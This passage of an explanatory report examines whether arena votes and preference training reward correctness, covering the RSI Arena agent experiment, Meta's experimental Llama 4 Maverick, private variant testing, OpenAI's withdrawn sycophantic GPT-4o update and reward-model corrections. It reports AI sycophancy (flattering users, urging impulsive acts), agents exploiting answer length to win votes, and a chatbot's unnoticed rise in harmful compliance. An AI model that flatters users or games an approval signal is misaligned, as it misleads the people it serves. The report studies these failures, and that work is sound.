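In Stage 2, each agent received its own chatbot's 213 to 276 battles and had three more days to improve the chatbot. A second arena then compared the new chatbots. NVIDIA Instruct was in both arenas unchanged, so the researchers could measure each chatbot's rating relative to it before and after Stage 2.

| Agent | Use of the battles | Change in rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Median answer, in tokens |
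|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | imitated preferred answers | +172 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | imitated preferred answers | +98 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | did not train on them | +68 | 342 → 460 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | imitated preferred answers | +60 | 269 → 375 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | preference pairs | +45 | 358 → 382 |
| Grok 4.7 | preference pairs | +10 | 454 → 401 |
| GLM-5.3 | imitated preferred answers | +9 | 523 → 414 |
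| GPT-6 Astra | rewrote answers itself | +6 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | preference pairs | −13 | 394 → 468 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | preference pairs | −14 | 335 → 322 |

Eight of the ten chatbots improved, even with style control, and the median gain was 28 points. *RSI Arena* acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. No group of agents had the same three days without the votes, so the extra training time alone might have produced the gains.

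MiniMax M3.1 Flash is the nearest thing to a control. This agent used its chatbot's own answers to public prompts for training instead of its battles. Its chatbot gained 68 points, more than seven of the nine chatbots whose agents did use the battles. One agent can't establish whether the votes caused the gains, but this result doesn't support the idea that they did.

The changes are also uncertain because they are measured against NVIDIA Instruct, which joined the first arena late. Its rating there could lie anywhere from 990 to 1,200, and any error in that rating shifts all ten changes by the same amount. If the rating was 28 points too high by chance, there was no median gain and only five chatbots improved.

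The chatbots that started lowest gained the most. The three at the bottom after Stage 1, trained by DeepSeek, Step and Muse, gained 172, 98 and 60 points. Part of this is probably chance, since a chatbot whose rating was low through bad luck tends to do better the next time. These chatbots also had obvious faults to fix. In Stage 1, a fifth of the DeepSeek-trained chatbot's answers were shorter than 150 characters, and many users presumably wanted longer ones.

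Five chatbots ended up writing longer answers and five shorter ones. Across the ten, the change in length has a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the change in rating, even though the ratings already adjust for length. This correlation falls just short of statistical significance. The Step-trained chatbot gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so there were other ways to improve. But a few hundred battles are very little data to learn from, and length is the easiest pattern to find in them. One agent looked through its battles, concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and adjusted its training answers and instructions accordingly. Another agent used a reward model to choose between versions of its chatbot, although by the agent's own measurement the model agreed with the votes only about as often as answer length did.

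### Benchmarks and safety after the votes

Benchmark results changed little in Stage 2, with a median change in overall progress of 2 points on the scale where NVIDIA Instruct is 100. Chat and instruction-following benchmarks rose by a median of 4 to 6 points, while SciCode, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test code and knowledge, fell by 2 to 4 points. On the benchmarks' own scales, each of these changes is less than one percentage point. Critics of preference training would expect this pattern, but the changes are too small to support an argument.

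Across the ten chatbots, changes in performance with users had no detectable relation to changes on benchmarks (correlation −0.19). The DeepSeek-trained chatbot gained 172 points with users and 4 on benchmarks. The MiniMax-trained one gained 68 with users and lost 18 on benchmarks. Most of that loss came from the format of its answers rather than a lack of knowledge. Nine out of ten of its GPQA answers no longer ended with the line that the scoring program searches for, so its GPQA score fell from 48% to 5%, while its MMLU-Pro and AIME scores rose slightly.

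The MiniMax-trained chatbot also became less safe. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a chatbot gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5, compared with 1.0 for NVIDIA Instruct. Training on votes doesn't explain the increase, because the MiniMax agent didn't train on its battles. Among the other agents' chatbots, harmful compliance mostly stayed level or fell. The agents' instructions never mentioned safety, and training that ignores safety can reduce it with or without votes. Users rated the MiniMax-trained chatbot higher after training, so their ratings didn't reveal the decline in safety.

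### The experiment nobody has run

The four experiments measured different things, and the gaps between them matter as much as the results.

| Experiment | Training signal | Votes or chat benchmarks | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on labels from nine reward models | up to +38 points | not reported |
| Malik and colleagues | reinforcement learning with 17 reward models | part of the average | average of mostly checkable tasks rose from 54.1 to just over 60 |
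| Fine-tuning with arena data | imitation of arena conversations | win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | MMLU from 66.5% to 65.9% |
| *RSI Arena*, Stage 2 | a few hundred battles per agent | median +28 points, no control group | almost unchanged |

Together, these experiments cast doubt on whether a rise in votes is a reliable sign of a rise in correctness. When researchers measured both in the same chatbots, people or an LLM judge saw large improvements that did not appear in scores on benchmarks with checkable answers. This evidence is limited because training was brief in the fine-tuning experiment and the agents in *RSI Arena* had few votes to work with, so correctness had little chance to improve in either.

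These experiments also give little support to the fear that training on preferences makes chatbots markedly less accurate. Any losses on knowledge and code were small, and the reinforcement learning runs with Tulu raised scores on mostly checkable tasks. But none of the experiments heavily optimized a chatbot for a reward learned from arena votes, which is when the damage should occur in theory. DPO on fixed pairs and imitation of preferred answers both keep the chatbot's output close to existing text. The Tulu runs did let the chatbot search for high scores, but the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run.

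The missing experiment is to train a reward model on arena votes, use it in reinforcement learning on a chatbot, and measure the chatbot's correct answers and new votes at regular intervals. Comparing this chatbot with a second copy, trained for just as long with a reward for correctness, would show how much more accurate it could have become. Arena has the votes and a reward model trained on millions of preferences, so it is better placed than any outside group to run this experiment.

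## Evidence from released models

Companies have tuned chatbots for users' approval on a much larger scale than in these experiments. They keep their training methods secret, so outsiders can only compare what a company released with how people reacted. Two of the best-documented cases date from April 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, in the first week of that month and advertised an Arena score of 1417 in its announcement. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) records that this score belonged to an "experimental chat" version. That version, which was not the model people could download, ranked second in the arena, where Meta had entered it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

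Testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than in the arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, when a user asked what time it was, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emoji but didn't answer the question.

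LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. A Meta spokesperson called the experimental model a "chat optimized version" that also performed well in the arena, according to a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets. He blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models. Neither statement identifies the data or reward that made the experimental version so popular, or whether Meta trained it on arena votes.

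LMArena then tested the downloadable version. By 12 April it ranked 32nd.

### What the drop in rank measures

The drop from second to 32nd is good evidence that tuning a model for voters can raise its rank by many places. It is much weaker evidence about correctness, because the experimental version could have been more or less accurate than the released one, or about the same. Meta did not release the experimental version, so outside researchers could not easily test it on benchmarks with checkable answers.

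Length and formatting seem to explain only part of the difference. With style control, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, still far above 32nd. It was one of the models that lost places when Chen and colleagues also controlled for emoji and tone. The remaining gap could come from other kinds of appeal or better content.

A rank of 32nd also makes the released version look worse than it was. The Decoder noted that neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick scored 49 on an index of seven standard tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time.

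Maverick was seriously weak at handling long texts, which arena votes could hardly have exposed. In a test of understanding long stories, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts that long far exceeded the arena's limit.

Some people who read arena battles concluded that voters were rewarding mistakes. The reviewer in Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that users consistently preferred Maverick's "often incorrect and overly verbose responses", though this is only one reader's impression. Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 arena votes it judged. A coin flip would have disagreed with about half if every vote had been a choice between two answers. The Berkeley graduate students who checked the facts disagreed with users far less often. Surge competes with volunteer voting, and some of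 its disagreements may be matters of taste, so its figure is not an error rate.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Meta also tested versions other than the experimental Maverick. Singh and colleagues collected random arena battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 anonymous Meta models in March alone, plus 16 on the leaderboard for image-related prompts. Over the three months, they found ten anonymous models from Google on the main arena, one from Reka, and none from academic labs.

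LMArena published scores only for models that developers released, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that voters liked best. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not confirm that Meta did this. They ran a trial to measure how much a developer could gain this way.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a March 2025 test in which two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can read images, were entered on LMArena. LMArena was not told that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

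LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the two scores' margins of error overlap. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the overlap doesn't refute the argument, because a developer who picks the highest of several scores benefits from this chance variation.

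The benefit depends on how much the scores vary and how many copies the developer enters. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score among N identical copies should exceed the model's true score by the following number of points.

| Identical copies tested | Standard error of 5 points | Standard error of 11 points, as in the Aya trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 10 | 22 |
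| 50 | 11 | 25 |

The standard error is typically 5 points after about 2,000 votes. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's figure. It added that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, which is also correct for identical copies.

Real variants differ, however. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The scores of the nine chatbots that Frick and colleagues trained from one Llama model had a standard deviation of about 17 points. The best of 27 variants that differed this much would score about 35 points above their average. Most of that lead would remain if new votes were collected, because voters really prefer that variant.

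Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose, not on arena data. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't refute the mechanism.

LMArena also argued that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best model. But "best" here means the model voters prefer. Choosing among 27 variants by arena votes is best-of-K selection applied to whole chatbots, with people in place of the reward model. A company can therefore optimise for arena preferences without training on votes. Since voters favour long answers, the wordiest variant could win even if it made a few more small errors.

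### The dispute over access

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since 1 March 2024 and that every developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said that large labs submit more because they develop more models, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

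LMSYS's (2024) published policy mentions "preview testing" with commercial and open-source developers. But in its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording left this unclear. Smaller developers may not have known that they could ask to do so.

On access to data, LMArena said the study put open models' share at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%. LMArena acknowledged that it showed the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and said that the biggest labs often have several of them. It also correctly pointed out that the study had used Arena-Hard, not the arena itself, to measure the gain from training on arena data.

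Private tests also give developers data. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant in the arena and 19.4% with three. A developer with 27 variants would learn a great deal about what arena users ask, even without the scores.

In its first public response, LMArena stressed that publishing only the released model's score stops developers from reporting their highest test result. The software developer Willison replied that this missed the study's most interesting point. A company that can submit dozens of models and release only the top scorer has a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the public never learns how the other versions did.

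### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but LMArena adopted neither. Its policy of 27 May (LMArena, 2025) marked a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score remained provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. According to Arena, this was replaced in September 2025 by a "preliminary" label for every model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

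Collecting new votes removes the part of a variant's gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a style voters like, since new voters have much the same tastes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) addresses the Maverick case more directly. A developer that previews a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Developers may still test multiple variants privately.

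Outside auditing has become harder in one respect. In May 2025, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from July, though not all the conversations. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data".

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

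The update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which are not arena votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this reward and several other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Because the changes were released together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed to the sycophancy.

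Before release, the chatbot did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

The failure of those user trials is especially relevant to arenas because the trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, usage patterns and preferences in side-by-side comparisons, which are much like arena votes. OpenAI does not give separate results for each measure, but the overall result was favourable. A company that both trains and tests a chatbot on users' approval is likely to miss faults that users don't object to. An arena ranking would have the same weakness if it were used to test a chatbot trained on arena votes.

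Other parts of the OpenAI case apply less well to arena votes. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, often in a personal conversation, whereas an arena voter sees two answers, and the second may reveal that the first merely agrees with the user. OpenAI also found that memory of past chats sometimes made sycophancy worse, and arena battles have no such memory. OpenAI did not report whether factual errors became more common. Sycophancy and inaccuracy are different faults, though a chatbot that validates users' doubts will presumably confirm some false beliefs.

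*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong". But OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It promised instead to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good. This seems more practical, as long as the company's tests can detect the problem.

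### Training on arena data and paying for it

NVIDIA has disclosed that it used arena votes to train the judge used with Nemotron 3 Nano. Arena encourages developers to learn from its data. Under the May 2025 policy, a developer that tested an unreleased model received the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes, and could request early access to other battles involving its models. In the April 2026 policy, Arena says it shares conversation data from such tests to help developers improve their models. A private test can therefore supply training data as well as a score, although the policy does not show which developers train on that data.

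Arena also sells AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, more than three times the level in December. According to Constantin, Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring.

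This gives Arena a reason to want developers to care about its users' preferences, and gives developers a more detailed picture of those preferences. It is not evidence that Arena favours paying customers in its rankings. When LMArena became a company, it promised to keep its evaluations "rigorous, neutral, and community-driven", and it has said early feedback is useful to both developers and the public. But even if the rankings are perfectly neutral, a company benefits from pleasing voters, and it can do so more efficiently if it buys detailed feedback on their preferences.

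## Attempts to make arena preferences track correctness

As long as developers benefit from pleasing voters, they will train models to do it. Several groups have therefore tried to make votes, or the rewards learned from them, depend more on whether an answer is correct. Some give voters more evidence before they vote, and others correct the reward model or clean up its training pairs. Developers of recent chatbots mostly take a simpler approach, using a program to set the reward wherever it can check the answer and a preference reward for everything else.

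### Running the code before the vote

Someone comparing two long programs on an ordinary arena page has to imagine what each would do. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that runs both programs before the vote. The voter sees the resulting web page, game, chart or printed output, and can click through it or edit the code. The site shows the two results only when both are ready, so a faster chatbot gains no advantage.

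In five months the site collected about 14,000 conversations with ten chatbots. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. They had recruited fifteen volunteers with programming expertise and given them written guidelines, so these votes are probably more careful than usual.

They then built a test, BigCodeReward, in which 15 LLM judges predicted the votes. Each judge made its predictions once from the code alone and once with the execution output, such as logs and screenshots. The judges could answer A, B or tie, with "both bad" counted as a tie, so guessing would score about 33%. These are the results for six of the judges.

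| Judge | Code only | Code and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

The output helped 13 of the 15 judges, and the median change was about five points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained most on diagrams, rising from 56% to 77%. The two that got worse were both InternVL3 models. They lost heavily on web design but gained a little on algorithmic problems, where the output is mostly text, so they probably had trouble reading the screenshots.

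Accuracy here means agreement with the votes. A judge that sees the programs' output predicts the votes better than one that doesn't, which suggests that voters judged the programs by what they did when run. But the test doesn't measure how much running the code improved the votes. That would have required a second group of voters who saw the same programs without the output, and unit tests to determine which group was right more often.

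Running a program once exposes crashes, blank pages and buttons that don't work, but not a sorting function that fails only on an empty list or a login page that stores passwords insecurely. Unit tests may miss these faults too.

### Citations that voters don't check

For factual answers, the equivalent step is to show sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find.

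To see whether voters used the citations, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each answer into claims. The model then compared each claim with the cited page and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. The researchers added the counts of each label to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as style control does with length and formatting.

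Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large a gain in votes as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction, so voters did not detectably penalize them.

These are correlations, and an irrelevant citation can accompany a true claim. Some pages labelled irrelevant covered closely related topics, but the answer drew an inference that the page didn't quite make. Even so, a reward model trained on these votes would learn to favour citations with little regard for what the cited pages contain, and a chatbot trained on that reward could easily add them.

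In a more encouraging experiment from the same study, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles, voters had no significant overall preference, but on factual look-ups they preferred the version that had searched. Voters can evidently reward better information even when they see no citations. The researchers attribute this preference to the precise figures, dates and names in the searched answers, although such details make an answer look authoritative even when they are wrong.

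A better citation checker would catch many unsupported claims, but it would still pass a claim that accurately repeats a mistake on the cited page. A voter who clicked the link to check the claim would pass it too.

### Why users prefer one data analysis to another

A vote would be more useful for training if it came with a reason. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected reasons in an arena for data analysis. Users upload their own data and a question, two AI agents each spend about twelve minutes on average producing a report, and the user picks one, with no option to call a tie. The site recorded 2,038 votes from 779 users, and 1,751 of those votes included at least one reason.

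The most common reason was "more complete", at 61%, followed by "more accurate" at 48% and "better charts" at 32%. Speed was cited in 11% of these votes. The researchers also estimated how each measured feature of a report affected its odds of winning, holding the other features and the choice of chatbots constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds by 1.68, and the same increase in tables multiplied them by 1.58. Word count had no clear effect, so charts and tables seem to influence these votes much as length influences votes in the text arena.

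Three LLM judges then compared 500 of the same pairs, and each agreed with the users about two thirds of the time. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the judges did so 57% of the time. The judges tended to prefer analyses that had used more tools, and their explanations focused on validation and on whether the statistics supported the conclusions.

The difference was largest in 37 pairs where the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in 15 of those pairs, while the judges picked it in 25 to 29. In one survival analysis, the user preferred the report with stronger charts. The judges preferred the other, which correctly handled subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the study ended and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

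However, the judges themselves decided which answer was "more correct", so it is unsurprising that they mostly preferred it. With 37 pairs, chance could also move the users' figure by about 16 percentage points either way. The result fits the findings of statistical studies of ordinary arena votes, but it is weak evidence by itself.

The reasons users give for their votes may be more useful than the comparison with judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among votes tagged "more accurate". A developer could train one reward model on those votes and another on votes for charts, then choose how much weight to give each. But the tag records what the user believed, which could be wrong. If the uploaded spreadsheet had a mislabelled column, the user and the judges could accept an analysis of the wrong variable, and the code could run without an error.

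### Pulling a reward model towards Arena scores

Arena scores can also correct a reward model after training. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five public reward models score answers from many chatbots to the same 805 prompts, then compared each chatbot's average with its Arena score. The two mostly rose together, but the reward models rated some chatbots far too high for their Arena scores. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, which sometimes outscored much stronger models. The other overrated chatbots had also gone through preference training.

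CHARM corrects this as follows.

1. Take an overrated chatbot, O, and a reference chatbot, R. Their Arena scores give the share of battles that O ought to win.
2. Have both chatbots answer 20,000 prompts, and score the answers with the reward model.
3. Convert each gap in score into a probability with the function σ, and average the results. This is the share of battles that O would win if the reward model were the voter.
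4. Find the number Δ that, when added to all of O's scores, makes the two shares equal.
5. Label the answer with the higher adjusted score as the winner of each pair, and train the reward model further on these pairs.

Suppose O is 35 points below R in the arena, so it should win 45% of battles, but the reward model's scores imply that it would win 85%. If the score gap were the same on every prompt, Δ would be about −1.9. With this adjustment, an answer from O that had led by one point on the reward model's scale would lose its pair, while one that had led by three would still win.

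Zhu and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers across several styles. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more appealing style. Each table cell gives the score before and after CHARM.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Mathematics | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 69.9 → 71.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 | 62.0 → 62.4 | 47.5 → 49.3 |
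| FsfairX | 67.7 → 68.5 | 62.5 → 64.5 | 63.2 → 63.3 | 44.9 → 45.4 |
| Mistral | 64.7 → 65.2 | 60.8 → 63.2 | 56.6 → 57.0 | 37.5 → 36.3 |
| GRM | 67.9 → 69.0 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 62.0 → 62.6 | 49.6 → 48.3 |
| BTRM | 66.3 → 66.0 | 60.0 → 60.2 | 61.3 → 60.5 | 37.1 → 34.8 |

The gains are modest and mostly in chat. Mathematics scores changed by less than one point in every case. The researchers conclude that CHARM makes reward models more robust to style, but three of the five models did worse on the hard pairs, which test that robustness.

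CHARM removed a preference for particular kinds of formatting. In the training pairs for the Skywork model, emoji had been 2.4 times as common in winning answers as in losing ones. After the correction, they were more common in the losing ones. The preference for bold text also reversed, but length hardly changed.

The correction also helped slightly in training. Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with the corrected Skywork model's labels, then tested it on instructions that a program can check. Under strict marking, the chatbot followed 68.5% of them, compared with 67.9% when trained with the uncorrected model's labels and 67.5% before training.

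CHARM moves rewards closer to Arena votes, which doesn't necessarily make them track correctness better. It lowers all of O's scores by the same amount, so it reverses the ranking of closely scored pairs regardless of which answer contains the mistake. If voters overrate a chatbot because it states wrong answers confidently, its Arena score will also be too high, and CHARM won't correct that error. Calibrating against style-controlled Arena scores might reduce the bias towards long answers, but it wouldn't correct for mistakes that voters don't notice.

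### Separating style from content

A more direct correction for length estimates how much a reward model's score rises with answer length and subtracts that amount. Like style control on the leaderboard, this penalises useful extra steps as much as padding.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a method with separate rewards for content and style, built from reference answers instead of votes. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with both rewards averaged 31.1 on five chat and instruction benchmarks. Training without the style reward lowered the average to 28.3, and training without the content reward lowered it to 18.1.

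Content clearly mattered more, even though several of those benchmarks use an LLM judge that could have rewarded style. But the method depends on good reference answers. It could mark down a correct point that the reference leaves out, or reward a mistake that the reference contains.

Larger reward models also separate style from correctness better without being explicitly trained to. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's account of training two reasoning chatbots, compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Style influenced the smaller models more, and the benchmark results of chatbots trained with them fell further when the researchers applied style control.

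### Choosing cleaner preference pairs

The models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which did well in the tests described earlier, use an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their developers focused on the data, gathering 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selecting 26 million of them for training.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. The team trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs in the unchecked data. LLM judges labelled these after seeing similar examples that people had verified. The team repeated this eight times and reached about a million pairs.

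The second stage was automated. Part of it used a reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its original label agreed with that model and with either the LLM judges or the best reward model so far.

One experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. Each score is an average over reward model benchmarks.

| Extra training data | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | – |
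| Annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| They also had notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| They also had search engines, code execution and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Annotators in the second row were in much the same position as arena voters, and their labels added almost nothing. The three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The annotators were not ordinary arena voters, but this is the best available evidence on how much votes improve when voters can look things up.

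Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the team's reward model. Filtering by LLM judges alone raised the score by 0.1. The team also got useful data from rejected pairs by swapping the winner and the loser, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

The strongest version, which includes these swapped pairs, reached 87.2% on PPE's correctness test and 79.8% on its arena votes, both far above the scores in the earlier comparisons. If no test data leaked into the public sources, at least about 80% of those votes are predictable, so noise limits vote accuracy less than the older results suggested. Data selection can't be the whole explanation for the higher scores, because a Qwen model of about the same size, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored 75.1% on correctness and 70.6% on votes, compared with 83.4% and 77.3% for the Llama version without the swapped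 pairs.

Nobody has published the same treatment of arena votes, but it looks feasible. The Berkeley students who fact-checked battles spent three to five minutes on each one. At that rate, checking all 135,634 votes in the 140k release would take 7,000 to 11,000 hours, which is a year or two of work for several people.

Checking existing pairs works only if the errors can be found. NVIDIA tried to create harder examples by asking strong language models for answers with subtle mistakes, but reports that this did not work. It had more success with answers that were slightly off topic. In Skywork's second stage, a mistake gets through if the reward models and the LLM judges all share it, and no person reviews the pair again.

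### Programs where possible, preferences elsewhere

Many current training recipes don't use a preference reward for mathematics. The Nemotron-Cascade recipe, for example, starts with supervised training, followed by five rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round uses a preference reward, and the other four use computed rewards for following precise instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

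The preference reward comes from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 82,000 pairs, a mix of human-annotated data and synthetic examples. The named sources do not include arena votes. NVIDIA excluded mathematics and competitive programming prompts from this round because it trusted the reward less on them. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, the chatbot's score on a competition mathematics exam dropped by 2%.

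These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After the preference round | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.5 |

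The preference round raised the programming score by more than ten points without using any programming contest prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which leaves more room to finish a problem. Correctness did improve, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reward model can recognise correct code.

The same round cut the share of checkable instructions that the chatbot obeyed by about 21 points. The reward favoured qualities that people like, even when they conflicted with a strict constraint in the prompt. The next round reversed the drop. However, scoring responses only with a program that checks constraints can give full marks to a bad summary for staying under 300 words. In early experiments, training on that signal alone lowered Arena-Hard scores.

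NVIDIA's table doesn't isolate the effect of each reward, because the prompts change with the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts. The correctness reward came from a program that checked final answers in mathematics, and the preference reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

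| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP (code) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Chat, preference | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics with program, half chat with preference | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with program, then chat with preference | 83.2 | 14.7 | 59.9 | 80.3 |

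Comparing the second and third rows is close to the experiment that earlier training studies lacked. On identical prompts, the preference reward gained 7.2 points on MATH500 without an answer key, compared with 8.2 for the program. The program did slightly better on the hardest mathematics and on code. Combining the rewards gave the best results, particularly when they were used one after the other, but the model in the last row also had twice as much training.

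These results suggest that a preference reward can teach more than style. Yin and colleagues examined the MATH500 errors and found that flawed reasoning became less common, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start.

These results don't settle the question for arena votes. The reward model was trained mostly on pairs filtered by LLM judges and other reward models, guided by a small set that people had checked. It is also among the best public models at picking correct answers, so a reward model trained on raw votes could do much worse. The runs lasted only 60 rounds of updates, and over-optimisation might appear only in longer ones. An untrained base model is also easy to improve, since just 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics.

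Dividing prompts between two rewards also leaves out the facts inside open-ended answers, such as the opening hours in a holiday plan. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) partly divides the answer itself, using a reward that combines a list of criteria for the prompt, an overall score, and code that checks any explicit constraints.

In its ablation, the full combination gave the highest and most stable results during training. The test was again IFEval, so adding constraint-checking code to the reward was likely to help. Code can check that a travel plan covers five days and stays within 400 words, but it can't check whether the museum is open on Monday without the opening hours, which a voter who hasn't yet made the trip doesn't know either.

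### From answers to completed tasks

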